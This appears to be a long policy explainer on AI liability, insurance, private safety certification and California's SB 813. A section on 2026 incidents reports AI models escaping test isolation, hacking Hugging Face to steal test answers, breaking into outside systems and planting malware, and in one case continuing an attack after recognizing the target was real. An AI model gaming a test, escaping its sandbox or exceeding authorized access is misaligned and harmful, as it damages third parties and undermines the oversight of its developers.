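The economist Robin Hanson would leave less to the jury by setting punitive damages with a fixed formula. He calls this "foom liability", after a slang word for sudden, runaway improvement in an AI system. The formula uses a checklist of danger signs, such as self-improvement, and each sign present multiplies the award. If the multiplier were three, an incident with four signs would cost the company 81 times the basic amount. Weil thinks the formula is arbitrary because it gives every sign the same weight. A jury would also still have to decide whether partial self-improvement counted. But Weil would welcome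 a simple formula that tracked the real risk, and a legislature could require juries to use it.

### Constitutional limits and politics

The Constitution limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court rejected an award of 145 times the compensation and said that few awards of ten times or more would be acceptable. Weil's drug company would pay 200 times the compensation. If the near miss in the running example also did $10 million of harm, the $95 billion award would be 9,500 times the compensation.

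Weil acknowledges the problem but notes that some precedents allow punitive damages many times larger than compensation. In 1993, the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. Weil's reasoning is similar, but his proposal involves far larger sums. The limits on punitive damages exist partly to give defendants fair warning of what they might have to pay, and Weil suggests that a statute could provide that warning. The statute would also have to drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove against an AI developer.

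Passing such a statute would be hard. Weil told AXRP that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that many state lawmakers are afraid to oppose the technology industry. The best opportunity may come if the public starts to demand a ban or a pause, since making companies pay for the risks they create would then look moderate.

### Races between developers

A developer in a race may accept a risk it would otherwise avoid. A company that spends extra time on safety may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't. Friedman cites Elon Musk, who said he had held back on AI and humanoid robots until he decided they were coming whether he took part or not.

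Liability partly addresses this concern, because every developer within reach of American courts would face the same rule. But a company that expects to become enormously rich by finishing first, or to fail if it finishes second, might take the risk anyway. Weil agrees that liability doesn't fully solve the problem of races and would add other policies, such as antitrust exemptions that let developers agree to slow down.

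Liability is harder to enforce against foreign developers. They would be liable for harm they did in the United States, but an American court might be unable to make them pay if they had few assets there. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but admits that it may not be feasible. Liability would also have little influence on a government that took over its country's AI developers.

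### Were the 2026 incidents near misses?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. They also got into accounts on four other online services. OpenAI called the episode an unprecedented cyber incident.

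Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. One model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the attacks.

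On August 5, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) described further incidents that OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute had disclosed, including one in which an agent faked identities to plant malware.

OpenAI's incident resembles Weil's drug trial. The models had a narrow goal and pursued it by means nobody had authorized, and OpenAI could hardly have been confident beforehand that they would stop at stealing test answers. The precautions probably overlap too, since stronger isolation and closer monitoring would make it harder for a model to cheat on a test or to do something much worse. The strongest contrary evidence is that the models seem to have had no goal beyond the test. A jury might decide that the chance of a catastrophe was tiny, and Porcaro describes the known loss of data as fairly benign.

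Anthropic's incidents are less clearly warning shots. The company considers them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behavior departs from what its developers intend. It thinks clearer instructions about which systems the models were allowed to attack would probably have prevented the problem. But such instructions would do little to stop a model that ignored them. The oldest of the three models kept attacking after it recognized that its target was real, whereas the newest stopped. The oldest model's behavior looks more like a warning shot than the faulty internet settings do.

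The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* similarly distinguishes between OpenAI's models escaping on their own, which would be a new problem for the whole industry, and an engineer setting up the test badly, which would be one company's mistake. Under strict liability, OpenAI would owe compensation either way. The distinction would matter for punitive damages, because fixing one badly designed test might barely reduce the catastrophic risk.

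Weil's remedy also works only if somebody sues. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to provide a full record of what the models did and to commit a large amount of computing power to defense, according to TechSpot. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, Axios reports, so a government case is still possible.

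Any plaintiff would have to overcome the usual obstacles to recovering for stolen data and lost money. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan proposes letting people recover for economic harm when a model behaves much as a serious wrongdoer would. They could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This rule would help Hugging Face, since a person who did what OpenAI's models did would probably face criminal charges.

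Anthropic went looking for break-ins that at least two of the victims had missed, and published what it found. Fortune (2026) reports that many people praised OpenAI for its openness. If each discovery could lead to billions of dollars in punitive damages under Weil's remedy, a company's lawyers might advise it not to look. The remedy would therefore work better with a duty to report near misses, or with lower damages for companies that report them voluntarily.

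The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on July 23, would not fill this gap. It would require large developers to report certain serious events only if they occur outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The July break-ins all happened during tests.

### Who would insure the risk?

Weil's insurance requirement works only if insurers will sell the coverage. Weil told AXRP in 2024 that policies tended to cover at most around $10 billion, which is a thousandth of the harm in the running example and far less than the $95 billion in punitive damages. Weil would let the limit depend on how much coverage developers can buy. If a developer could buy $100 billion of coverage, courts would use ordinary compensation for harms up to that amount and count only larger ones toward punitive damages. Some states, including California, forbid insurance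 against punitive damages, so insurers there would have less reason to worry about near misses.

Insurers have recently become more cautious about covering AI. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley sought permission from US regulators to exclude some AI-related claims from business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Some specialists were offering AI cover instead. Armilla, a startup, began selling cover in 2025 through the Lloyd's of London market for losses from AI tools that perform badly. This helps a company whose chatbot gives customers wrong answers, but it does not insure against a $10 trillion disaster. In October 2025, Friedman still treated commercial insurance against AI catastrophes as a future possibility.

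The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear plant operators to buy insurance and limits their liability for an accident. Operators must also contribute if another operator's reactor has a serious accident, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. The public bears the risk of any harm beyond the limit.

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested Price-Anderson as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that Price-Anderson guarantees some compensation but does nothing to make operators worry about the worst accidents. Weil thinks that is tolerable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a reactor safe. They don't know how to make a highly capable AI system safe, so Weil wants developers to bear as much of the catastrophic risk as possible.

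Friedman would have other AI developers pay what the responsible company can't. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, according to a formula based on factors such as computing power and AI revenue. If the other developers were worth $4.5 trillion together, the industry could pay $5 trillion of the $10 trillion, and its expected liability would rise from $50 million to $500 million.

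The responsible company would still pay only $50 million itself. The plan improves safety mainly by making competitors pay the other $450 million, which gives them a reason to watch the company. Friedman expects them to share safety research and agree on common practices and outside audits, and would exempt this cooperation from antitrust law if necessary. Competitors probably could not see enough of each other's secret work to notice a danger in time. They might also use the agreements to keep new companies out of the market.

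Cristian Trout, who studies insurance for AI, proposes making the government the insurer of last resort. Developers would have to buy this cover, with fees based on experts' estimates of the risks they create. Trout argues that Weil's use of punitive damages has no precedent and may be unconstitutional, and that courts may struggle to find small harms that reliably indicate the larger risk.

A fee avoids all three problems. The $500 billion company would pay $950 million for the risk it now leaves to others, whether or not its model ever caused a near miss. It would have a reason to buy the $200 million safeguard if that halved the fee.

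But the experts would have to estimate the risk before the model had failed, which is Weil's general objection to taxing AI risk in advance. If their estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the right fee could be anywhere from $95 million to $9.5 billion. Developers would have an incentive to argue for the lower figure.

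## How would certified private bodies set and check safety standards?

A private standards body decides which precautions a developer should take, then checks whether the developer has taken them. This is a more modest task than pricing the risk of catastrophe, which an insurance fee requires. But the body also needs developers as clients, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

### Ball's proposal

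Under Dean Ball's 2025 proposal, a government commission would license the private bodies. A federal commission might include the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and members appointed by Congress and the president. A state commission might include the state's attorney general and the leaders of its public research universities. The commission could also investigate the private bodies and revoke their licenses, but it would have no broad power to write rules for AI.

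Each body would write its own standards. Ball leaves their content open, but suggests that good oversight might encourage developers to check their training data for security vulnerabilities, make their models harder to trick into ignoring safeguards, monitor accounts for illicit requests and let the government test models before release. The bodies would certify companies, not individual models, partly because developers change their models almost weekly. Certification would therefore also depend on a company's security, its research practices and the models it uses only internally.

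Ball wants several bodies to compete, perhaps with one for open-weight models (which anybody can download) and another for startups that build AI agents. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he argues that nobody yet knows how to measure the safety of AI systems, so the first rules will probably be wrong. Governments can imprison people and seize their property, so their rules should be predictable and hard to change. Private bodies lack those powers and can experiment more freely.

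The liability shield gives developers a reason to join. Ball compares them to telephone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue for carrying the fraudsters' calls. The comparison is imperfect, because a telephone company can rarely recognize a fraud in progress, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse to help with one. Ball also argues, in a Hyperdimensional essay that set out an earlier version of the plan, that a shield would make it less risky for developers to disclose new dangers. Without one, a developer that discovers a danger that would be expensive to fix has a reason to keep quiet, so that it can later tell a court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

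### When would a developer lose its protection?

The private body could withdraw protection from a developer that broke its standards. A developer would also lose protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence (carelessness far worse than ordinary negligence). The table applies these rules to the hospital attack, assuming the developer held a certificate when it released the model.

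| What happened | Does the shield block the patients' negligence claim? |
|---|---|
| The developer met the standard, which required tests for hacking misuse | Yes |
| The standard did not require the tests, and the developer skipped them | Yes, unless skipping them was grossly negligent |
| The developer falsely told the auditors that it had done the tests | No |
| The body withdrew the certificate before the attack | No |
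| No criminal was involved, and the model escaped from the developer's own test | No |

The patients lose most when the private standard does not require testing. In the earlier calculation, a developer that skipped $8 million of testing and monitoring was negligent, but with a certificate it would probably owe nothing. The patients are therefore worse off whenever the standard requires less than a court would have.

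The commission could also revoke the private body's license, which would end the protection of every developer the body had certified. If the commission did so after investigating the hospital attack, the patients would benefit only if the law applied the revocation to past harm.

Ball suggests some weaker shields. Full protection could stop at a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above it, the developer could have only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. The hospital attack, at $2 billion, might well be above the threshold. Alternatively, the law could offer only a presumption but apply it to every tort claim. Ball expects some developers would then not join. None of these versions would stop a state from suing under other laws, such as its consumer protection statute.

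### Regulatory markets

Ball drew heavily on an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first published in 2019. In the latest version, *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they propose that the government decide what results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company in the regulated field would have to hire one. Because the law would compel developers to take part, it would not need to offer them a liability shield, and the hospital's patients could keep their right to sue.

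Hadfield and Clark describe how this could work for biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which would test the developer's models by trying to make them do dangerous things. A group of experts would license these companies. To get a license, a company would have to show that its tests could justify high confidence that even skilled attackers could not use a model to help terrorists make biological weapons. The experts would keep checking the companies' work and replace this general principle with more specific requirements as they learned more.

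Developers could choose between private regulators and switch from one to another. Hadfield and Clark want the regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, so a regulator that missed the government's safety target would risk losing its license. To enforce this, the government has to be able to tell when a regulator misses the target. It can do this for self-driving cars by counting accidents, but the worst AI risks are catastrophes that have never happened, so for those it would depend on its experts' judgment of the tests.

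Hadfield (2026) also proposes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that developers register their frontier models with the government. They would disclose in confidence how they trained and tested each model and what risks they know about. This would give officials some information of their own for judging the private regulators.

There may also be too few developers to support a competitive market of private regulators. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three companies would not be enough, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. Frontier AI is close to that situation.

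### Voluntary standards without a license

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, would give the government a smaller role. Companies, academics, engineers and civil society groups would agree on standards in organizations like those that wrote the internet's technical rules, and developers would decide which standards to adopt. The government would police anticompetitive behavior and punish companies that falsely claimed to follow a standard. Mueller and Yoo accept that this is a second-best solution but argue that a regulator would do worse, partly because it can't afford the experts. They cite salaries of up to $800,000 for new AI PhDs.

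Companies have less reason to adopt a standard that only costs them money than one that makes their products work together, and they might prefer organizations that write weak standards. Mueller and Yoo reply that a company doing this would risk public anger, stricter regulation and lawsuits, in which its failure to follow a respected standard could count against it. Ball's full liability shield would remove much of the pressure from lawsuits, so the two proposals are hard to combine.

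Hadfield and Clark object that industry standards leave political choices to people whom voters cannot remove. Engineers could write safety standards for steamboat boilers because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about what makes a hiring system unfair. The public may also be unable to read the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 international AI standards, under a license that forbade sharing them. Preventing attacks on hospitals seems closer to the boiler case because people agree on the goal, but they still disagree about how much useful capability to give up for a small reduction in risk.

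### Would competing bodies lower their standards?

If developers can choose who checks them, they may choose the most lenient body. To counter this, Ball would let the commission end the protection of all of a body's clients at once. He imagines a developer, "Ganthropic", that releases a model with a well-known security flaw because the fix needs too much computing power. Attackers steal the data of hundreds of millions of users. Investigators discover that Ganthropic's private regulator had quietly agreed to overlook some problems. The regulator loses its license, and its clients lose their protection, including "BlopenAI", which did nothing wrong. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid bodies with a reputation for being lax.

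In Ball's example, however, BlopenAI can find another private body. Suppose that the shield is worth $50 million a year to a developer and that using a lenient body saves it $8 million a year (both figures are invented). If revocation would leave the developer without the shield for a year, it should avoid the lenient body once the annual chance of revocation exceeds 16%. If it could get a new certificate in three months, it would lose only $12.5 million, and the threshold would rise to 64%. A longer wait for a new certificate would make the threat of revocation stronger, but it would also punish innocent clients more. The commission might then hesitate to revoke, especially if the body had certified most of the industry.

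Credit rating agencies are the usual example of how private certification can fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created complicated mortgage investments paid the agencies to rate them and could switch to another agency. The agencies gave good ratings to many investments that later collapsed. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, points out in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that the agencies faced serious scrutiny only after the crisis.

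Hadfield and Clark say that the law had protected the agencies from liability for their mistakes and that no government body formally oversaw them. Ball's commission would provide such oversight, but formal oversight can still fail. The Federal Aviation Administration was responsible for supervising Boeing's safety work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, and Hadfield and Clark describe that supervision as grossly underfunded.

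### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on auditors' conflicts of interest comes from Gujarat, India, where private auditors check the pollution from industrial plants. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different way of hiring and paying these auditors over two years. The sample contained 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programs.

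The 240 plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements, chosen at random, to check the auditors' reports.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

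Under the old system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. Under the new system, they reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants passed when they should have failed. Duflo and colleagues also found that plants in the new system reduced their pollution. The reduction matters most for AI policy because it shows that better audits can change companies' behavior as well as auditors' reports.

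The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat checks or the bonus. It also concerned something a second inspector could measure, whereas no instrument can measure the chance that a model will help somebody attack a hospital. An inspector could still repeat an auditor's tests, or find out that the auditor never did them.

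Random assignment would end the competition for clients that is supposed to produce better methods in Ball's proposal and in Hadfield and Clark's. The commission could preserve some competition by giving more work to the most accurate auditors. But officials would then need to judge which auditors are accurate, and their lack of expertise was a main reason for using private bodies. Paying auditors from a central pool is easier to combine with letting developers choose them. It would stop developers from rewarding a lenient auditor with higher fees, though they could still reward it with more business unless its income was fixed.

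Ball suggests other protections against conflicts of interest. The law could make a body's staff sell their shares in AI companies, keep people who recently worked in the industry off its board, and limit how many of its employees came from the industry. These rules would stop individuals from profiting directly, but the organization would still need clients.

### Other objections to Ball's plan

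In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht praises the plan but doubts it would work for the most dangerous models. A developer that believes it is about to transform the world may not care about a lawsuit several years later, so it has little reason to join. If it refuses, the private bodies can't stop it from releasing a model. The government would have to keep its own experts to handle such a case, and Leicht worries that politicians would stop paying for them once private bodies took over the everyday work.

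Leicht also expects national security concerns to interfere with private auditing. A developer could claim that its models were too sensitive for a private auditor to examine. The government could also require such expensive security from auditors that few new ones could enter the market, which would leave officials choosing which auditors compete.

Leicht's remaining criticism is that the shield gives legislators a reason to leave the liability system unpredictable. If courts applied the Hand formula perfectly, a careful developer would never owe damages for negligence, and the shield would save it little except legal fees. The shield is valuable to such a developer mainly because courts are expensive and make mistakes. Ball answered in a comment that he "rejects the casino" of seemingly random liability. Leicht replied that the plan keeps liability unpredictable to frighten developers into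 joining, and leaves every other new technology exposed to it. A legislature could avoid this problem by making certification compulsory, as Hadfield and Clark propose, but Ball wants it to be voluntary.

Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, found Ball's plan appealing and possibly realistic in the current political climate. He commented on a shared copy, and Ball answered some of the comments. In *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, Brundage describes the exchange as unfinished and his comments as quick reactions.

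Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues gave a more developed view in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They note that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they want the field to move toward payment that does not come directly from the audited company. Possible payers include insurers, which lose money if an audit misses a danger, and a regulator-managed fund. *Frontier AI Auditing* does not recommend a particular method, because there is little evidence beyond a few studies. Ball, Weil and Trout are among the many coauthors, though not every coauthor endorses every claim.

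### What would a good audit look like?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computer security, its decisions about safety and the models it uses internally. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can judge little beyond a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information and take less on trust. At the highest, they could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say that nobody yet knows how to reach the top two.

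An annual audit, like the one Ball proposes, would be too slow to catch some changes, because a company's model can change in a week even though its safety culture may change little in a year. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors review the organization periodically and after a major release or incident, and use software to watch for faster changes. A certificate would lapse automatically when the facts it was based on were no longer true.

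They also want a body to oversee the auditors. Congress created one for finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It writes standards, inspects audits and punishes bad auditors. A similar board for AI would have many of the same duties as Ball's commission, but more control over the standards.

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety tests of frontier AI, many of them for governments. In other industries, an auditor's independence often comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its income. An auditor that works only for frontier developers could hardly stay below even the 15% limit, because it would need at least seven clients paying equal amounts.

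### Private checking in practice

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside testers examined a model without seeing much of the company that built it. The testers worked under individually negotiated contracts, which often limited what they could publish. They also depended on the developer for access to its next model, which gave them a reason to soften their criticism.

Two developers had gone somewhat further. OpenAI asked outsiders to criticize its assessment of the risks of its gpt-oss model and showed them unpublished earlier drafts. Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to comment on a report about the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models. METR reviewed the company's methods, test results and descriptions of the safeguards.

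Assessors working inside a company might notice problems that someone testing only the finished model would miss, such as a badly isolated test environment like those behind the July 2026 break-ins. If they also had a right to publish their findings, the company would find it harder to hide a bad result. Redactions could still conceal something important, though METR has read the full version of one safety document and told the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

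OpenAI and Anthropic invited these reviews. As long as developers take part voluntarily and negotiate the terms, a company can keep assessors away from anything it wants to hide.

### Hassabis's proposal for a single body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of private body, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

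Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily to the body Demis Hassabis has proposed, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Hassabis said a more formal system could follow quickly once the tests had proved reliable, and he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. It would also decide which models counted as frontier models. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that the leading developers would pay for the body, but that its board should include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community.

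Google has proposed a similar body, the Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO. In the podcast *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), the company's president of global affairs pairs it with existing laws for less capable systems. Three days after Hassabis's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that White House officials were reviewing a plan based on FINRA, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan.

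With only one body, developers could not shop around for the most lenient one. They also could not leave a bad one for a better one, so there would be none of the competition that Ball, and Hadfield and Clark, want. The main danger would be the industry's influence over its only regulator. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that the companies would help fund FARO, supply much of its knowledge and help run it. Google also wants FARO to consider how quickly American companies can bring models to market, which could make it harder to justify a delay when the evidence is incomplete.

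Hassabis wants the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide pause if models become too dangerous, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. But as long as participation is voluntary, a developer that disagreed could release its model anyway.

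## What became of the liability shield in California's SB 813?

California legislators worked on SB 813 for about a year and a half. The bill began as a trade much like Ball's, offering protection from lawsuits in return for private certification. Legislators removed the protection but kept a form of private checking.

In March 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, put the plan into SB 813, which had started a month earlier as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. The part about lawsuits changed three times across the official versions, which CalMatters reproduces.

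The table applies the four approaches to a version of the hospital attack in which the developer skipped the $8 million of testing and monitoring, the patients can prove this, and the model nevertheless had a valid certificate or audit.

| Version | Effect of the certificate or audit | What happens to the patients' negligence claim |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defense, except for intentional misconduct | They lose |
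| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care until it receives evidence to the contrary | They present their evidence and the case continues |
| January 2026 | None stated | The case follows ordinary negligence law |
| July 2026 and the final law | Evidence "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | The jury weighs the audit against the skipped tests |

### A complete defense

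An affirmative defense defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves every part of it. Under the March 2025 version, a defendant would only have had to show that a private body called a multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO) had certified the model when the injury happened. The state attorney general would have approved MROs for three years at a time. The hospital's patients could have proved that the developer's carelessness let the attack happen and still received nothing.

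This shield was stronger than the one Ball proposed, because its only exception was for intentional misconduct. It also wasn't limited to developers, so a company that used someone else's certified model could rely on it.

Ball and Gillian Hadfield praised the bill in *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The office promised certified developers "certain legal protections" but did not explain how far those protections went.

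### The Judiciary Committee's objections

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on April 29, called the shield near total immunity. It argued that immunity would leave victims without compensation and give companies less reason to be careful. Even if a certificate offered no legal protection, it might attract developers because customers and government buyers would trust a certified model more.

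The analysis gives the example of a company that buys a certified AI application for its self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family can't recover damages from the company or the developer. The MRO might lose its state approval, but that would not compensate the family.

The family could argue that the company committed intentional misconduct by using the cars after noticing the problems. But the committee's staff considered intentional misconduct an extremely high bar, and the company presumably did not want anyone to die. An exception for recklessness, like Ball's, would probably have let the family sue.

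The staff also expected the shield to discourage companies from looking for dangers, since a company that never examined a certified model could hardly have intended the harm the model caused. Ball instead expects a shield to encourage companies to look, by making disclosure less risky.

How a company can lose its protection determines which effect is stronger. Under Ball's plan, a developer that deceives its auditors loses the shield, so it has a reason to report what it finds. Under the March version, a developer that hid a danger might eventually lose its certificate, but it would normally keep its defense for any injury before then. The committee's concern was therefore justified for this bill, even if Ball is right about a better-designed one.

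The Senate Judiciary Committee staff also had little confidence in the MROs and worried that competition for clients would lower their standards. Each MRO would audit its own independence from the AI industry. The attorney general could approve or reject an MRO's plan but not modify it, and could punish misconduct only by revoking approval.

### Consumer groups and plaintiffs' lawyers

Three groups, including the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. The drone's developer would owe nothing if the system was certified at the time, even if the attorney general had already started to revoke the MRO's approval or the MRO had started to withdraw the certificate. The groups thought the state should require AI developers to accept regulation, as it does with makers of other dangerous products, instead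 of offering them immunity to volunteer.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that the shield was unnecessary. They correctly said that a developer could already tell a court it had followed an MRO's standards, which would help if the standards were good. They also argued that victims should not lose their rights because of poor standards. These lawyers earn money from lawsuits, so they had a financial reason to oppose the bill.

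### Fathom and the industry groups

Fathom, an AI nonprofit, sponsored the bill through its advocacy arm, Meridian. It told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations had the expertise to become MROs, and that it was one of them. The three consumer groups doubted that any other organization in the United States could qualify. They also read the bill as requiring the attorney general to approve at least one MRO, even if no applicant met the minimum requirements.

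Fathom might therefore have become one of very few sellers of a certificate that protected its buyers from almost every injury claim. This conflict of interest made the lack of outside checks on MROs more serious, though it doesn't show that Fathom's arguments were wrong.

Fathom, which supported a later version of the bill, argued that private bodies could update their standards as the technology changed and would put technical experts in charge. It also expected a "race to the top", in which safer companies would gain an advantage over competitors by earning verification. This competition requires customers to be able to tell a strict private body from a lenient one. The March shield would have weakened it, because even a certificate that no customer trusted would have protected a developer in court.

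Two business groups opposed the bill even though it would have protected many AI companies. TechNet, which represents technology companies, wanted California to rely on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. It also worried that the MROs would leave out people in the industry who understood how to apply safety rules in practice. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise to choose MROs, and it objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm."

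The libertarian Reason Foundation was more favorable in *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*. It liked the offer of legal protection to companies that cooperated voluntarily, which it saw as a possible alternative to heavy-handed regulation. It worried mainly that the MROs might gradually acquire coercive powers, as FINRA did. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against FINRA for trying to expel a brokerage without enough government oversight.

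### A weak presumption

McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The Judiciary Committee then approved the bill 10 to 0.

The new wording would have changed much less for an injured person. Plaintiffs could have overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Anyone who sues for negligence already needs evidence of carelessness, so the hospital's patients could have used their proof of the skipped tests both to overcome the presumption and to support their negligence claim. The presumption might still have helped a developer end a weak case early, or led some judges to demand stronger evidence.

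The presumption also covered only developers, so the self-driving car company would have lost its protection. Because it concerned only reasonable care, a plaintiff with a strict product liability claim might have avoided it.

The bill then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills would cost the state. Its staff warned that the attorney general's new duties could be expensive and that disputes over the presumption could lengthen trials. The committee held the bill back on May 23, 2025, so the bill went no further that year.

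### The shield disappears

McNerney revived the bill on January 5, 2026, without the presumption. A new state commission would take over from the attorney general, and the MROs became independent verification organizations, or IVOs. The IVOs would still certify models, but a certificate would have no stated effect in court. The Senate passed this version 31 to 7 on January 27.

Removing the shield met the main objection of the consumer groups and plaintiffs' lawyers. They were still listed as opponents in late January, but they were not on the Assembly's list in July, after McNerney had rewritten the bill again. Removing the shield also took away a developer's strongest reason to seek certification, and TechNet now complained that the bill lacked clear incentives.

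In the June version, the commission would write standards itself. A minimum standard would show whether an AI system complied with California law, and an advanced one would show whether it went well beyond the law's requirements. A staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), described the IVOs as "super-auditors" that would apply the advanced standards.

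The Chamber of Commerce replied that seven commissioners could not know enough to judge standards for fields as different as health care, banking and transportation. TechNet pointed to similar plans in Ohio and Connecticut and predicted that developers would face conflicting rules in different states.

The committee's July amendments added the sentence that makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The bill had by then gone six months without a liability shield, so this wording did not directly replace the presumption.

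McNerney also removed the commission, which staff of the Assembly Appropriations Committee expected to cost the state tens of millions of dollars. On August 24, he gave its remaining duties to the existing Government Operations Agency and dropped both sets of standards. The Assembly passed the final version 67 to 6 on August 30, and the Senate agreed to it 37 to 0 the same day, according to the official history on CalMatters. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9 as Chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes.

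### What the law does

SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The agency then has until January 1, 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO. It must also decide how auditors apply and when to suspend them, for example over a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity. There may therefore be no approved IVOs until 2028.

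The agency will approve auditors, not AI models. An auditor must show that it can assess the risks of an AI system and explain its methods. No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. Illinois, by contrast, passed a law in 2026 that requires annual audits of large frontier developers.

The rule on payment changed in the last week. On August 24, the bill defined an IVO as financially independent of the company it assessed. Two days later, McNerney replaced this with a rule that lets an IVO charge that company a reasonable market rate, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. An IVO still can't depend on the company for its operations or management.

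A developer therefore can't promise a bonus for a good report. But it can rehire an IVO after a good report and switch to another after a bad one. The law does not require the random assignment or central payment used in the Gujarat trial.

Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security information, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The report does not have to include its assessment results, so the public may learn how an IVO tests models without learning which ones did badly.

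The agency must also hold working groups to identify safety standards. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which partly addresses TechNet's complaint that the original plan left out the industry.

Anthropic supported the final bill. It argued that independent experts should "check the homework" of developers, and that IVOs could examine the models themselves, whereas ordinary audits look at a company's internal controls. It also wanted lawmakers to go further and require safeguards that outside experts evaluate.

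### What an audit will mean in court

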